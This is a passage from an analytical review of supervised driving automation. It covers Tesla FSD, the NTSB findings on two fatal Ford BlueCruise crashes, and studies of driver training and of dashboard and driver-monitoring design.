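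Without a list, it is natural for a driver to treat the car as another human driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that this works well and brings the driver's mental model into line with the car. Because the network learned from people, it merges and gives way much as they do, and the screen shows its planned path. Before pulling out onto a main road, the car begins to turn the steering wheel and creep forward, so the driver can see what is coming. Their argument is plausible for ordinary manoeuvres, but they do not test it with drivers. It is least likely to hold in unusual situations, where the network may fail in ways that no human driver would. A path drawn straight ahead may look the same whether the car is about to brake for a van or has not recognised it.

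Some weaknesses are still easy to learn because drivers encounter them often. For example, Nebot and Berrio Perez report that FSD gets into the correct lane too late before some turns, and sometimes obeys a lower speed limit outside the hours when it applies. But a fault that would cause a serious crash may be so rare that most drivers never see it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system would crash once every 10,000 miles on average if its driver did not step in, and that each driver covers 12,000 miles a year. If these failures occur at random, the chance that a driver sees none in a year is

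e^(−12,000/10,000) = e^(−1.2) ≈ 30%

If engineers make the system ten times better, a driver's chance of going a whole year without having to prevent a crash rises to e^(−0.12), or about 89%. Drivers who have such a year could reasonably wonder why they are still watching. But a million people using the improved system would together have to prevent 120,000 crashes a year, which no driver can discover from his or her own trips.

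Software updates make experience even less useful. One person interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues said that after each update he had to rebuild his trust by finding out what the car could now do. Another said that at a junction he knew well, the car did the same thing 98 times out of 100 and then "out of the blue it does something different". According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the network in version 14 is about 30 times as large as the one in version 12. A driver who learned how the old one behaved may have to start again without being told what has changed.

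In March 2026, Nebot and Berrio Perez expected Rivian to introduce a similar supervised system that year, and Mercedes-Benz to introduce one with the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's design runs a neural network alongside a conventional rule-based system and switches to the rule-based system when confidence in the network falls. This may well be safer, but the driver could have to predict two different styles of driving.

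### Miles driven and crashes reported

Many people now have cars with automation that they are supposed to supervise. The NTSB cites a study by US regulators and carmakers that found lane centring on 54% of 2023 models. The carmakers in the study accounted for 80% of the US passenger fleet but did not include Tesla. Other estimates depend heavily on what counts as Level 2. Mukherjee and colleagues quote both 46.5% and 85% for new cars in 2022. All these figures measure how many cars have the equipment, not how often drivers use it.

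The best-known figures on actual use concern FSD. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Lambert that drivers had covered more than a billion miles with it. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the total at tens of billions of miles by early 2026, but cite no source. Only Tesla has the records needed to check either number.

Tesla also publishes crash rates, which it uses to claim that FSD is about seven times safer than an average driver. Its chart for non-highway driving shows about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on, against roughly 0.7 million for the US average. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that this average includes drunk drivers and old cars with no safety technology. The advantage falls to 1.7 times when FSD is compared with Teslas driven manually with the safety features active. This figure still does not adjust for where and when people choose to use the system.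 It also measures the car and its supervisor together, so it cannot show how often the car would have crashed alone.

The trade outlet CBT News reported that Tesla had the highest fatal crash rate of any brand in a US dataset, at 5.6 fatal crashes per billion miles. The figure comes from an analysis of 2018 to 2022 models by the car-search site iSeeCars. This brand-wide rate does not separate automated from manual driving, so it is not evidence for or against the safety of FSD.

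Official crash reports are also hard to compare. Since July 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla learns of most of its crashes through data that the cars transmit. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford staff monitored, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when an investigator asked about it. The NTSB therefore thinks many crashes are missing from the database.

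### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The car hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither he nor the Mustang had braked or steered away. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit.

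The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was visible from about 400 m away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. With hard braking and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, as in the earlier calculation, the Ford needed about 120 m to stop. An attentive driver could have avoided the crash, but not necessarily easily, because a driver can see a distant car without noticing that it has stopped. Its image hardly grows at first. A woman driving by hand had come upon the Honda about 5 to 15 seconds earlier and narrowly avoided it with a quick lane change.

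The Ford's driver monitoring system saved the last five seconds of data on his gaze. The distances below are calculated from the car's recorded speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 167 m | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 s | 120 m | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 s | 107 m | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 s | 53 m | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 s | 40 m | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
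| 0.2 s | 7 m | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for 1 second out of 5, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The first of these glances came at about the last point where he could still have stopped.

Laboratory research helps explain why such a glance might not have been enough. NTSB cites experiments in which people watched short clips of road scenes. Viewers could usually spot a hazard within half a second when half of the clips contained one, but they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the clips did. Drivers rarely encounter a stopped car on a quiet motorway at night, and they do not expect one whether or not their own car is steering itself.

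He had also looked away earlier. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away continuously for 5 or 8 seconds, depending on where he was looking. Adding the 4 seconds from the table, NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the first alert came at the end of a long look, so most of that look fell just before the 30-second period. The recorded glances within the period add up to about 10 to 13 seconds. This leaves out any shorter glances between the alerts, so the true total could easily be as high as NTSB's.

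Even so, the monitor classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than 5 seconds, and a glance back of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The longest look at the screen listed in the table was 1.6 seconds, well short of that limit. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look back at the road for 0.2 seconds and keep repeating this, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert. A monitor that added up repeated glances away from the road, as Euro NCAP's tests require, would have been more likely to detect his distraction.

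The monitor also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, in which his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. According to the table, he was looking at the screen at that moment, which could lower his eyelids and make him look much as he would if he were falling asleep. NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both drivers died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver, a 23-year-old woman, braked or steered away.

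The monitor recorded the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds and classed her as attentive with high confidence. The photograph from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with both eyes open, but her forearms are resting on the steering wheel and her left hand is holding a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone.

The NTSB tested whether the monitor could have missed a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone there, held first one way up and then the other. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so the system can estimate the direction of his gaze but cannot detect a phone between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

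She was probably using the phone. Phone company records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but investigators never had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

The evidence of impairment is stronger. A hospital measured 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her blood serum three and a half hours after the crash. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so NTSB divided by 1.2, which gives 0.105. It then added back what her body would have eliminated in the meantime, at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL an hour:

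- at the slow rate, 0.105 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14 g/dL
- at the fast rate, 0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.19 g/dL

Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent. Another test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the laboratory's records do not show when the sample was taken, so it is hard to say how much THC added to any impairment.

She was also travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45. The stopped cars could have been visible from about 160 m away. With hard braking and a sober driver's reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she would have needed about 110 m to stop, which left about a second and a half to spare. At 45 mph she would have needed only 55 m and had about five seconds to spare. She may have had less time at either speed, because a car in front of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and nobody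 knows how long it had blocked her view.

### What the evidence shows about belief

NTSB's (2026) news release said that drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. The release does not mention alcohol, the first cause that the full report gives for the Philadelphia crash.

The full report defines "overreliance" as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or using it in situations for which it was not designed. By this definition, anyone who stops monitoring a Level 2 system while using it is overreliant, whatever they believe about the car. The finding of overreliance is reasonable as a description of what the drivers did, but it does not establish that either of them had a mistaken mental model.

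The San Antonio driver declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer, so NTSB relied on what he told police at the scene and on Ford's notes of a later conversation. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station and had seen only "a black thing". He told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen but had definitely been paying attention to the road. He did not say, in any of the statements NTSB reports, what he expected BlueCruise to do about a stopped vehicle.

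The NTSB concluded that the driver understood the system's functions and limits, because he had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and spoken knowledgeably about it to Ford. But the manual did not mention the cruise control's 65 mph limit. It stated that the collision warning and emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but warned that they might work less well at night. Ford told investigators that it would not have expected emergency braking to respond in such conditions. An experienced owner who had read the manual carefully could still have believed that the car would stop.

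The driver's eye movements show that he was relying on the car to steer, because nobody can safely look away from the road for five seconds at 75 mph while steering by hand. The car could be relied on to hold its lane on that road, and it did. His eye movements do not show whether he was also relying on it to brake for a stopped vehicle or simply did not expect one.

Even less is known about the Philadelphia driver's beliefs. She told police the car was in "auto drive" and that she was doing no more than 64 mph. She may have thought the car was driving itself, or "auto drive" may just have been her name for BlueCruise. NTSB did not interview her either, and could not establish how experienced she was with the system. Its report nevertheless states that unfamiliarity was not a factor in either crash, which in her case is an assumption.

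Her speeding, at least, did not depend on the automation. Just under two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was available but not switched on, she was driving at 77 mph with her eyes off the road, though she may only have been looking down to switch it on. Hands-free mode came on 86 seconds before impact.

### Mistaken beliefs and other explanations

Here is how the evidence from the two crashes bears on the main explanations.

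| Explanation | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| The driver expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle | Possible, but there is no statement about it | Possible, but "auto drive" is the only hint |
| The driver did not expect a stopped vehicle | Likely, as traffic was sparse | Likely at 3 a.m. |
| The driver's attention drifted | Little sign, as he was reading a screen | Hard to separate from the alcohol and the phone |
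| The driver deliberately misused the system | Unclear, as he was following directions | Likely, if she was using a phone |
| The driver was impaired | Police found no signs | Around twice the legal standard for alcohol |

Neither crash closely resembles those on the Swedish test track, where drivers were looking ahead and waited for the car to act. The San Antonio driver barely looked at the road, and the Philadelphia driver probably had a phone in the line of sight to the road. There is no sign that either driver recognised a stopped vehicle and then relied on the car to respond. If a mistaken belief about the car contributed, it probably did so earlier, by making it seem safe to look at something else.

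A better mental model of the system, such as knowing how radar treats stationary objects, would probably have made little difference in the Philadelphia crash. The driver had a lot of alcohol in her blood and was travelling 27 mph over the limit, so she was already ignoring dangers that everyone knows about.

The San Antonio crash is a better candidate. A driver who knew that his car might not brake for a stopped vehicle at 75 mph would have had good reason to look up for longer. But some drivers on the test track crashed even after a class on such limits, so knowing about this one might not have prevented the crash. The driver may also have overestimated himself, thinking that a quick look every second or two was enough to keep track of the road, as many people do when they use a navigation screen in an ordinary car. The monitor could have encouraged this belief, because it gave no alerts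 as long as he kept glancing up.

Earlier crashes show a similar mixture. The NTSB has named inattention due to overreliance as a cause in every Level 2 crash it has investigated. The first was in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver had used Tesla's Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. This shows that he rarely held the wheel, but not what he thought the car would do. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a driver was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla steered into a damaged barrier. Playing the game is evidence of deliberate misuse.

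Investigators also see only trips that end in a crash. To work out how much the San Antonio driver's glances raised his risk, researchers would need to know how often other BlueCruise drivers look at their screens in the same way and arrive safely. The Ford's monitor kept a detailed record of gaze only after a crash, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking.

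## Teaching drivers what the system can and cannot do

The owner's manual for the car in the San Antonio crash did not specifically mention that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow down for stationary vehicles. One remedy is to teach drivers about such limits. Experiments consistently find that training improves what drivers know about these systems, but there is much less evidence that it helps them supervise the systems better.

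### What drivers receive and what they use

Manuals differ considerably between brands. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed manuals from 12 carmakers. Adaptive cruise control appeared under names such as Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, Distronic Plus and Smart Cruise Control, and the manuals gave different operating speeds for it. They often warned about heavy fog or radar interference, but the researchers wanted more detail about the situations in which a driver should be ready to intervene.

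Dealers have little time to teach buyers what the automation can and cannot do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the market research firm J.D. Power, which found that buyers spent about an hour choosing a car, an hour negotiating, half an hour on paperwork and half an hour on delivery. Dealers have to explain the automation in that last half-hour, along with everything else about the car.

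Many owners would not welcome a longer handover at the dealership. In focus groups reported in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025), owners of Level 2 cars said they had learned mainly by trial and error. They liked learning in the car but rejected a demonstration by dealership staff. They wanted something easy to use that they could take at their own pace.

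The researchers then tested which training materials people would use without being told to. Participants believed they were trying out a new electric car, and drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route with its Level 2 system. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route. More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and participants were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book.

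Study participants may be more willing to accept lessons than owners driving to work. The researchers also chose a route with light traffic and started each lesson where they judged it safe, which would be hard to do on every road. They did not test whether participants learned anything, so the result shows only that drivers will accept lessons in the car.

### Strong and weak mental models in a simulator

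*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020) was one of the first studies of whether drivers who understand a system better also respond better when it fails. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA's motor clubs help to fund, supported the work. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues gave 231 people four multiple-choice questions about adaptive cruise control, then recruited a "strong" group from those who got three or more right and a "weak" group from those who got one or none.

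The researchers then widened the gap between the two groups. The strong group saw diagrams of situations the system could not handle, and a researcher answered their questions in detail, explaining, for example, that the radar detects only what is directly ahead and so may pick up merging cars late. The weak group learned little more than how to work the controls. Both groups then took a longer test.

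| | Strong group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Had driven with adaptive cruise control before | 18 of 39 | 3 of 39 |
| Test score on what the system does | 94% | 79% |
| Test score on its limits | 92% | 47% |
| Collisions in the simulator | 3 | 5 |

After the test, each participant drove in a simulator for about 40 minutes, steering by hand while the cruise control managed the speed. In three events, the system failed to respond to something ahead: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. When the motorcycle appeared, the participant's car sped up towards it.

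Among drivers who switched the system off, the weak group did so later in all three events, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The weak group also came closer to the obstacle (p = 0.04). In each event, drivers with higher test scores tended to switch the system off sooner. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.36 in size, so test scores accounted for only about 10% to 13% of the variation in response times. In a fourth event, the system did respond to a slow vehicle, and the two groups' response times did not differ significantly. This would make sense if knowing the system's limits matters mainly when the car reaches one.

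The study does not show that teaching produced the difference, because Gaspar and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. Many more people in the strong group had used adaptive cruise control before, and they may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in cars. Both groups also answered a question about detecting motorcycles shortly before meeting one, which may have made them more alert than they would be on an ordinary trip.

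### An experiment that varied training and capability separately

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) varied what drivers were told about a car independently of what it could do. Their 96 participants drove an Infiniti Q50 that steered and controlled its own speed. The researchers set the steering either to handle most curves or to wander from side to side within the lane and need help on curves. With each setting, they told some drivers beforehand that they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances" and others that they would "likely need to intervene".

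The drivers first spent about 45 minutes on public roads. Those who had heard the more optimistic description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of the time sampled, regardless of how well the car steered. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 9.3, so the true effect could be very large or close to nothing. The description did not significantly affect how much drivers looked away from the road on this drive. Later, on a test track, drivers of the more capable car looked away for about one second more in every 15 if they had heard the optimistic description rather than the cautious one.

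On the track, participants made 12 runs at 40 mph, sometimes texting or watching a video. The seventh run included a surprise event. For half of the participants, a safety driver with concealed controls steered the car partly out of its lane. For the others, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal another braking to 20 mph. Neither the description nor the car's real capability significantly affected how long drivers took to resolve the event. Thirteen drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter intervened. Several attentive drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and said they wanted to "see what the car would do".

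Before the remaining runs, the researchers told participants that no further surprises were planned. Drivers nevertheless became more careful, and the change did not differ significantly between the groups. The odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by about half, and the share of time they spent looking away while watching a video fell by 8 percentage points. Nobody drove all 12 runs without a surprise, so people might have changed anyway, but growing used to the track would probably have made them less careful. Their ratings of trust in the steering did not fall significantly, another sign that questionnaires can miss changes in how people supervise.

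### Why the two studies may disagree

The simplest explanation is that Gaspar and colleagues taught the strong group about the kinds of failure they later met, while Russell and colleagues did not. The two descriptions in the Russell study differed only in their information about steering on curves and where lane markings had worn away. Half of the participants in that study met a slow vehicle, which was a problem for the cruise control, and the others met a drift that the safety driver caused.

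The groups in the Russell study may also have differed less in what they believed than the groups in the simulator study. The optimistic and cautious descriptions differed by only a few sentences, and the drivers who heard them did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the steering. In the simulator study, the groups' overall test scores were 93% and 66%.

The teams also timed different things. Gaspar and colleagues timed how long drivers took to switch the system off or, if they left it on, to change lanes. Russell and colleagues timed the whole event, which with the slow vehicle could end when the cruise control had matched its speed. The time recorded for a driver who did nothing could therefore depend on the car.

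The two studies' statistical results are also more similar than their conclusions. Gaspar and colleagues treated the effect of mental models on switch-off time as a difference, with a test statistic of 3.3. Russell and colleagues reported a statistic of 2.8 for the effect of the descriptions and treated it as no difference. If both are ordinary chi-squared statistics with one degree of freedom, the p-values are about 0.07 and 0.09. But Russell and colleagues do not report which group was slower, so the two effects may be in opposite directions.

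Both results are compatible with teaching having a modest effect. A driver who has just learned about a particular limit may respond to it sooner, while a general impression of how capable the car is may mainly affect where the driver's hands and eyes are beforehand.

### Limits, sensors and responsibility

Lists of system limits quickly become long. The training materials by Zhang, Guo and colleagues covered eight situations in which the cruise control or lane keeping might fail. The cruise control might not detect a motorcycle, a stationary vehicle or a car cutting in, and might not brake hard enough if the car ahead stopped suddenly. The lane keeping might fail in fog, at a lane closure, on a sharp curve or where the lines had faded. DeGuzman (2023) argues that such training may be impractical because drivers have so much to learn and remember. In a survey for the same doctoral thesis,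 knowledge of limits did not significantly affect trust or willingness to rely on the system among drivers who already had experience with the technology.

Explaining how the sensors work could shorten the list of limits. A driver who knows that the steering depends on a camera reading lane markings can work out that fog, snow and worn paint are likely to cause trouble. An explanation also gives the driver a reason to treat stopped vehicles differently from moving ones, which ordinary experience does not. The strong group in the simulator study received some explanation of this kind along with descriptions of specific limits, so its separate effect is unknown. Explaining the sensors would help less with an end-to-end system, because knowing that the car has cameras does little to help a driver work out what the neural network has learned to recognise.

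Another approach is to teach drivers what they must do, regardless of what the car can handle. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared this with teaching the system's limits. They found no difference between the two in drivers' knowledge or intended reliance on the system, and both lowered trust in situations where the system might not work.

*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports a simulator experiment that compared training about the driver's responsibility, training about the system's limits, and no training. When nothing on the road indicated a coming event, drivers who had learned about their responsibility made fewer glances of three seconds or longer at another task than either of the other groups. Drivers who had learned about the system's limits took over more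 slowly than those with no training, according to a summary of the experiment by DeGuzman and colleagues. They may have spent time checking the situation against what they had learned, but this is a guess.

Most drivers already seem to know their duty, as nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants did, so it is surprising that teaching them about it helps. The training may work by making the duty feel more important. If so, its effect could fade as the car keeps driving well.

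### Better test scores and the same decisions

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, tested whether knowledge carries over into decisions. In their first experiment, all 60 participants learned what three systems did and where they became unreliable. Some also answered questions and received feedback, and others learned about distraction and overtrust. Feedback had the largest effect on test scores. Knowledge of adaptive cruise control rose by 29 percentage points in the group that received feedback and by about 11 or 12 points in the other groups.

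The participants then drove in a simulator, where they were supposed to switch a system off when it reached a limit. All three groups made the right decision about 70% of the time. In the second experiment, another 60 people watched a video or had a lesson in a real car, with or without practice. Those taught in the car learned more, but again no kind of teaching led to significantly better decisions.

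Drivers can know a limit of the system and still not apply that knowledge. Lane keeping needs visible lane markings, and in the second experiment 82% of drivers switched it off when the lines faded. Only 17% did when a vehicle ahead hid the line, which causes the same problem for the system but looks different to the driver. There were also 28 collisions in the experiment's 540 trials, 12 of them on a sharp curve, where drivers most often seem to have missed the curve or expected the cruise control to slow down for it.

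These experiments may understate how useful training is. Neither had an untrained group, so they compare kinds of teaching and cannot show how people would have driven without any. In the first, the simulated systems kept working beyond their stated limits, and a few participants said they had left a system on because they could see nothing going wrong. A driver who does that while watching closely may still be supervising well.

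### Practice with failures

Practice might help drivers recognise a limit as well as remember it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 36 people who had never used these systems to read manuals, study a short illustrated summary on a tablet, or practise the eight difficult situations in a simulator. The summary improved understanding the most. On the road, people who had studied it switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as those who had read manuals, and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. The paper describes this as safer engagement, but how often drivers use a system does not measure how well they supervise it.

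A quiz may also favour the summary, since it asks for the kind of facts a summary contains. The benefit of practice might appear only when a system fails, and researchers cannot safely cause a failure on a public road. Some indirect evidence for practice comes from the effect of a single surprise in Russell and colleagues' study and from the benefit of meeting rare situations in Pradhan and colleagues' small simulator study.

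Drivers also have to spot hazards. Wang (2024) concludes that new drivers of Level 2 cars need training in both hazard perception and the system's limits. The study's hazard training came from research on ordinary driving, and a version designed for people supervising automation might work better.

### Previews of what the car would do

*Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) proposes a safer way to explore a system's weaknesses. The person drives by hand while a copy of the automation runs in the background. The copy receives the same information about the road and shows what it would do and what it predicts would happen next, but it cannot control the car. A driver approaching stopped traffic could find out whether the system would have braked, without depending on it to do so.

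Private motorists have no other easy way to get this kind of practice. This method also needs no written list of limits, which would make it useful for end-to-end systems. After a software update, drivers could preview the new version before using it.

The evidence so far is very thin. Ten people watched three-minute videos. Five saw the automation change lanes, and five saw previews of when it would. All ten then predicted the timing of lane changes in eight short clips. The preview group had a lower average error score (0.67 compared with 1.09) but was less confident (0.55 compared with 0.78).

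Shen and colleagues weighted the errors by each person's confidence. If they multiplied the two, low confidence would itself lower the error score. Dividing each group's score by its average confidence gives about 1.2 for the preview group and 1.4 for the other, a much smaller difference than between the weighted scores. The prototype also showed only when the car would change lanes, so the study provides little evidence on whether previews would help a driver realise that a car is not going to brake.

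### The case against relying on training

Most of these experiments tested people soon after teaching them, but an owner may not encounter a particular limit for months. The drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' road study tended to forget limits they never encountered, and a software update may change how the car behaves in the meantime. People who rent a car, borrow one or buy it second-hand may never have been taught its limits.

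The more basic objection is that knowing about a limit is only the first step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has to know the limit, recognise that the car has reached it, and act soon enough. Half of drivers know the limit, 40% of those recognise it on the road, and 75% of those act in time. The share who respond successfully is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 15%

If training raises the share who know the limit from 50% to 90%, the result is

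0.9 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 27%

This is a large improvement, but 73% of drivers still fail. Doubling the share who recognise the situation, from 40% to 80%, would help slightly more, bringing the share who succeed to 30%, even if nobody learned anything new. The calculation leaves out drivers who don't know the limit but see a hazard and brake without waiting for the car to respond. Still, it may help explain why some drivers in the Swedish experiments crashed after a class about the kind of failure they met.

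### What defenders of training propose

Defenders of training reply that these are mostly objections to a single lesson on the day of purchase. *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (Horrey, Domeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports on an expert workshop that recommended teaching drivers repeatedly over the life of the car and giving them information when they need it. The car could use its records to choose lessons about the systems a person actually uses. Interactive lessons like those Greatbatch and colleagues tested could also reach borrowers and second-hand buyers, and carmakers could change them with each software update.

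Teaching drivers their responsibility avoids some of the objections. The instruction to keep watching and to brake without waiting for the car is short, applies to every Level 2 system and stays valid after updates. Drivers can also follow it without recognising which limit the car has reached. The 2024 simulator results on glances are encouraging, but drivers with this training took over about as quickly as those with no training.

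*Certified to Drive* (2025) goes further and proposes mandatory training and certification for drivers of partly automated cars, drawing on aviation. Because the certificate would belong to the driver, the requirement would also cover people who borrow or rent cars. But airlines train their pilots repeatedly and on particular types of aircraft, whereas a motorist who qualified once could be driving a very different system a few years later.

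Teaching drivers about a limitation when it becomes relevant is the most promising way to deal with forgetting, but also the least tested. In the Mustang Mach-E, a reminder that the cruise control will not slow down for stationary vehicles would be most useful as the car passes 65 mph. Such a reminder is hard to distinguish from a well-designed display.

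## Designing displays, steering and driver monitoring to support supervision

A reminder that appears as the car passes 65 mph would reach even drivers who have forgotten their training or never had any. Carmakers can build several kinds of help into a car, each addressing a different mistaken belief. A driver may be wrong about which functions are on, whether the car can handle the next bend, or whether anyone still has to watch the road.

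### Six goals for the interface

Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, set out six goals for an automated car's interface. They use the word broadly, to include the feel of the wheel and pedals and the way the car moves, as well as its screens and sounds. The interface should:

1. help the driver understand what the car can do and which functions are on
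2. encourage trust that matches the system's abilities
3. keep the driver attentive enough to intervene when necessary
4. avoid surprises
5. make the driver comfortable, by reducing uncertainty and stress
6. be easy to use.

The goals of comfort, trust and attention can conflict. Carsten and Martens expect that as a system becomes more reliable, drivers will be more comfortable and trust it more, but pay less attention and respond more slowly. Surprises then become rarer but more serious. Carsten and Martens also prefer signals that drivers can respond to by habit, because working out what an icon means takes time, and a driver may have only seconds to avoid a collision.

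To avoid surprises, Carsten and Martens want the driver to be able to see the system's state, predict its actions and get warnings early enough to respond. In the case of the stopped van, prediction is the hardest part. A screen can easily show that the cruise control is on, but this does not help the driver predict that it will ignore the next vehicle. They based their recommendations on earlier research and on cars then on sale, and did not test whether cars that follow the recommendations are easier to supervise.

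### Showing which functions are on

Mode displays are meant to correct false beliefs about whether the driver or the car is steering, and which of them is controlling the speed. The usual signal is a small steering-wheel symbol that is green or blue while the car is steering. The driver has to work out from this symbol which parts of the driving they still have to do.

Carsten and Martens think a driver should be able to tell the state of the automation from one short glance. In the Volvo and Mercedes models they examined, the symbol turned from green to grey when automatic steering was on but not working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as required, would notice this only by chance. Some cars also switched off their automatic steering without a sound, so the first sign might be the car drifting out of its lane. Carsten and Martens want cars to make a sound whenever a function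 switches itself off. They see little use in displaying the SAE level and would rather show whether the car can change lanes or handle a roundabout.

They also want carmakers to agree on standard symbols and similar controls. A familiar control can cause mode errors if it works in an unfamiliar way. In 2016, US regulators required Fiat-Chrysler to recall more than a million vehicles with an electronic gear selector that looked conventional but moved differently. Some drivers believed they had put the car in Park when they had not.

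The wording of a take-over request may also affect how quickly people respond. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch videos of a drive and respond to requests to take over. Some requests named the action needed (changing lane or speed), while others gave only a general alert. People took 585 milliseconds on average to respond to requests that named the action and 628 milliseconds to respond to general alerts. Interrupting people with a word puzzle reduced this advantage but did not remove it.

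At 70 mph, a car travels little more than a metre in 43 milliseconds, so the time saved is not very useful in itself. A specific message could help more by preventing wrong actions, like those of the two Gothenburg drivers who adjusted their hands instead of pressing two buttons. The laboratory task was too easy to test this, since people made errors in fewer than 1% of trials with either kind of request.

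Some cars show much more than a symbol. Tesla's screen displayed the lane markings and surrounding vehicles that the car had detected. If the car missed a van, the driver could discover this only by looking away from the road and noticing that the van was absent from the screen. Carsten and Martens therefore think such a display is better at building trust than at prompting a Level 2 driver to intervene.

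### Showing when the system is near its limit

Reliability displays are meant to counter the belief that a system working now will also cope with what comes next. They typically use a gauge or a changing colour to show how close the system is to its limit. The driver must still work out what is causing the problem and whether to act.

*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) compared a continuous reliability display with a single takeover request six seconds before a failure. Drivers in the simulator took over better with either than with no display. When something on the road also suggested that a failure was coming, they appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the request. The display's gradual change may have given them time to connect the reading with what they could see ahead.

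*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) measured the gaze, knowledge, driving and trust of 40 people aged 39 to 65 over three weekly sessions in a simulated Level 2 car. One group had a display that showed only which functions were on. The other group's display added a cloud symbol, which turned yellow and then red as the system approached a limit, and a message that explained the cause and what to do. In this group's car, two falling notes meant that drivers had to steer, and three meant they had to control the speed as well. The steering wheel became stiffer while the car was steering and jerked three times when automatic steering stopped.

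The table shows where the fuller display made a statistically significant difference.

| Situation | Looking at the instruments beforehand | Knowledge of the system | Driving after automation switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | About five times as much | Better on one question | No difference |
| Missing lane markings | 13% of the time, compared with 5% | No difference | No difference |
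| Traffic jam | No difference | Better on one question | No difference |
| Fog | No difference | No difference | 0.3 m from the lane centre, compared with 0.4 m |

Drivers knew more about the limit in bends but did not drive better there, and they drove better in fog without knowing more about that limit. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that in fog, people responded to the size and colour of the cloud, which they could see without looking directly at it. In bends, they may have read the message, which taught them something but took attention. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it afterwards and did not test it. The gain in knowledge is also uncertain, because the groups differed only slightly, and on only 2 of 12 questions.

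For one of those two questions, participants rated the false statement that the cruise control can brake to match the speed of the vehicle ahead, whatever that speed is. This belief matters most for the stopped van. On a scale where 10 was the correct answer, the group with the fuller display averaged 3.8 and the other group 2.0. Both groups leaned towards believing the statement, although a tutorial had described the system's limits before they drove.

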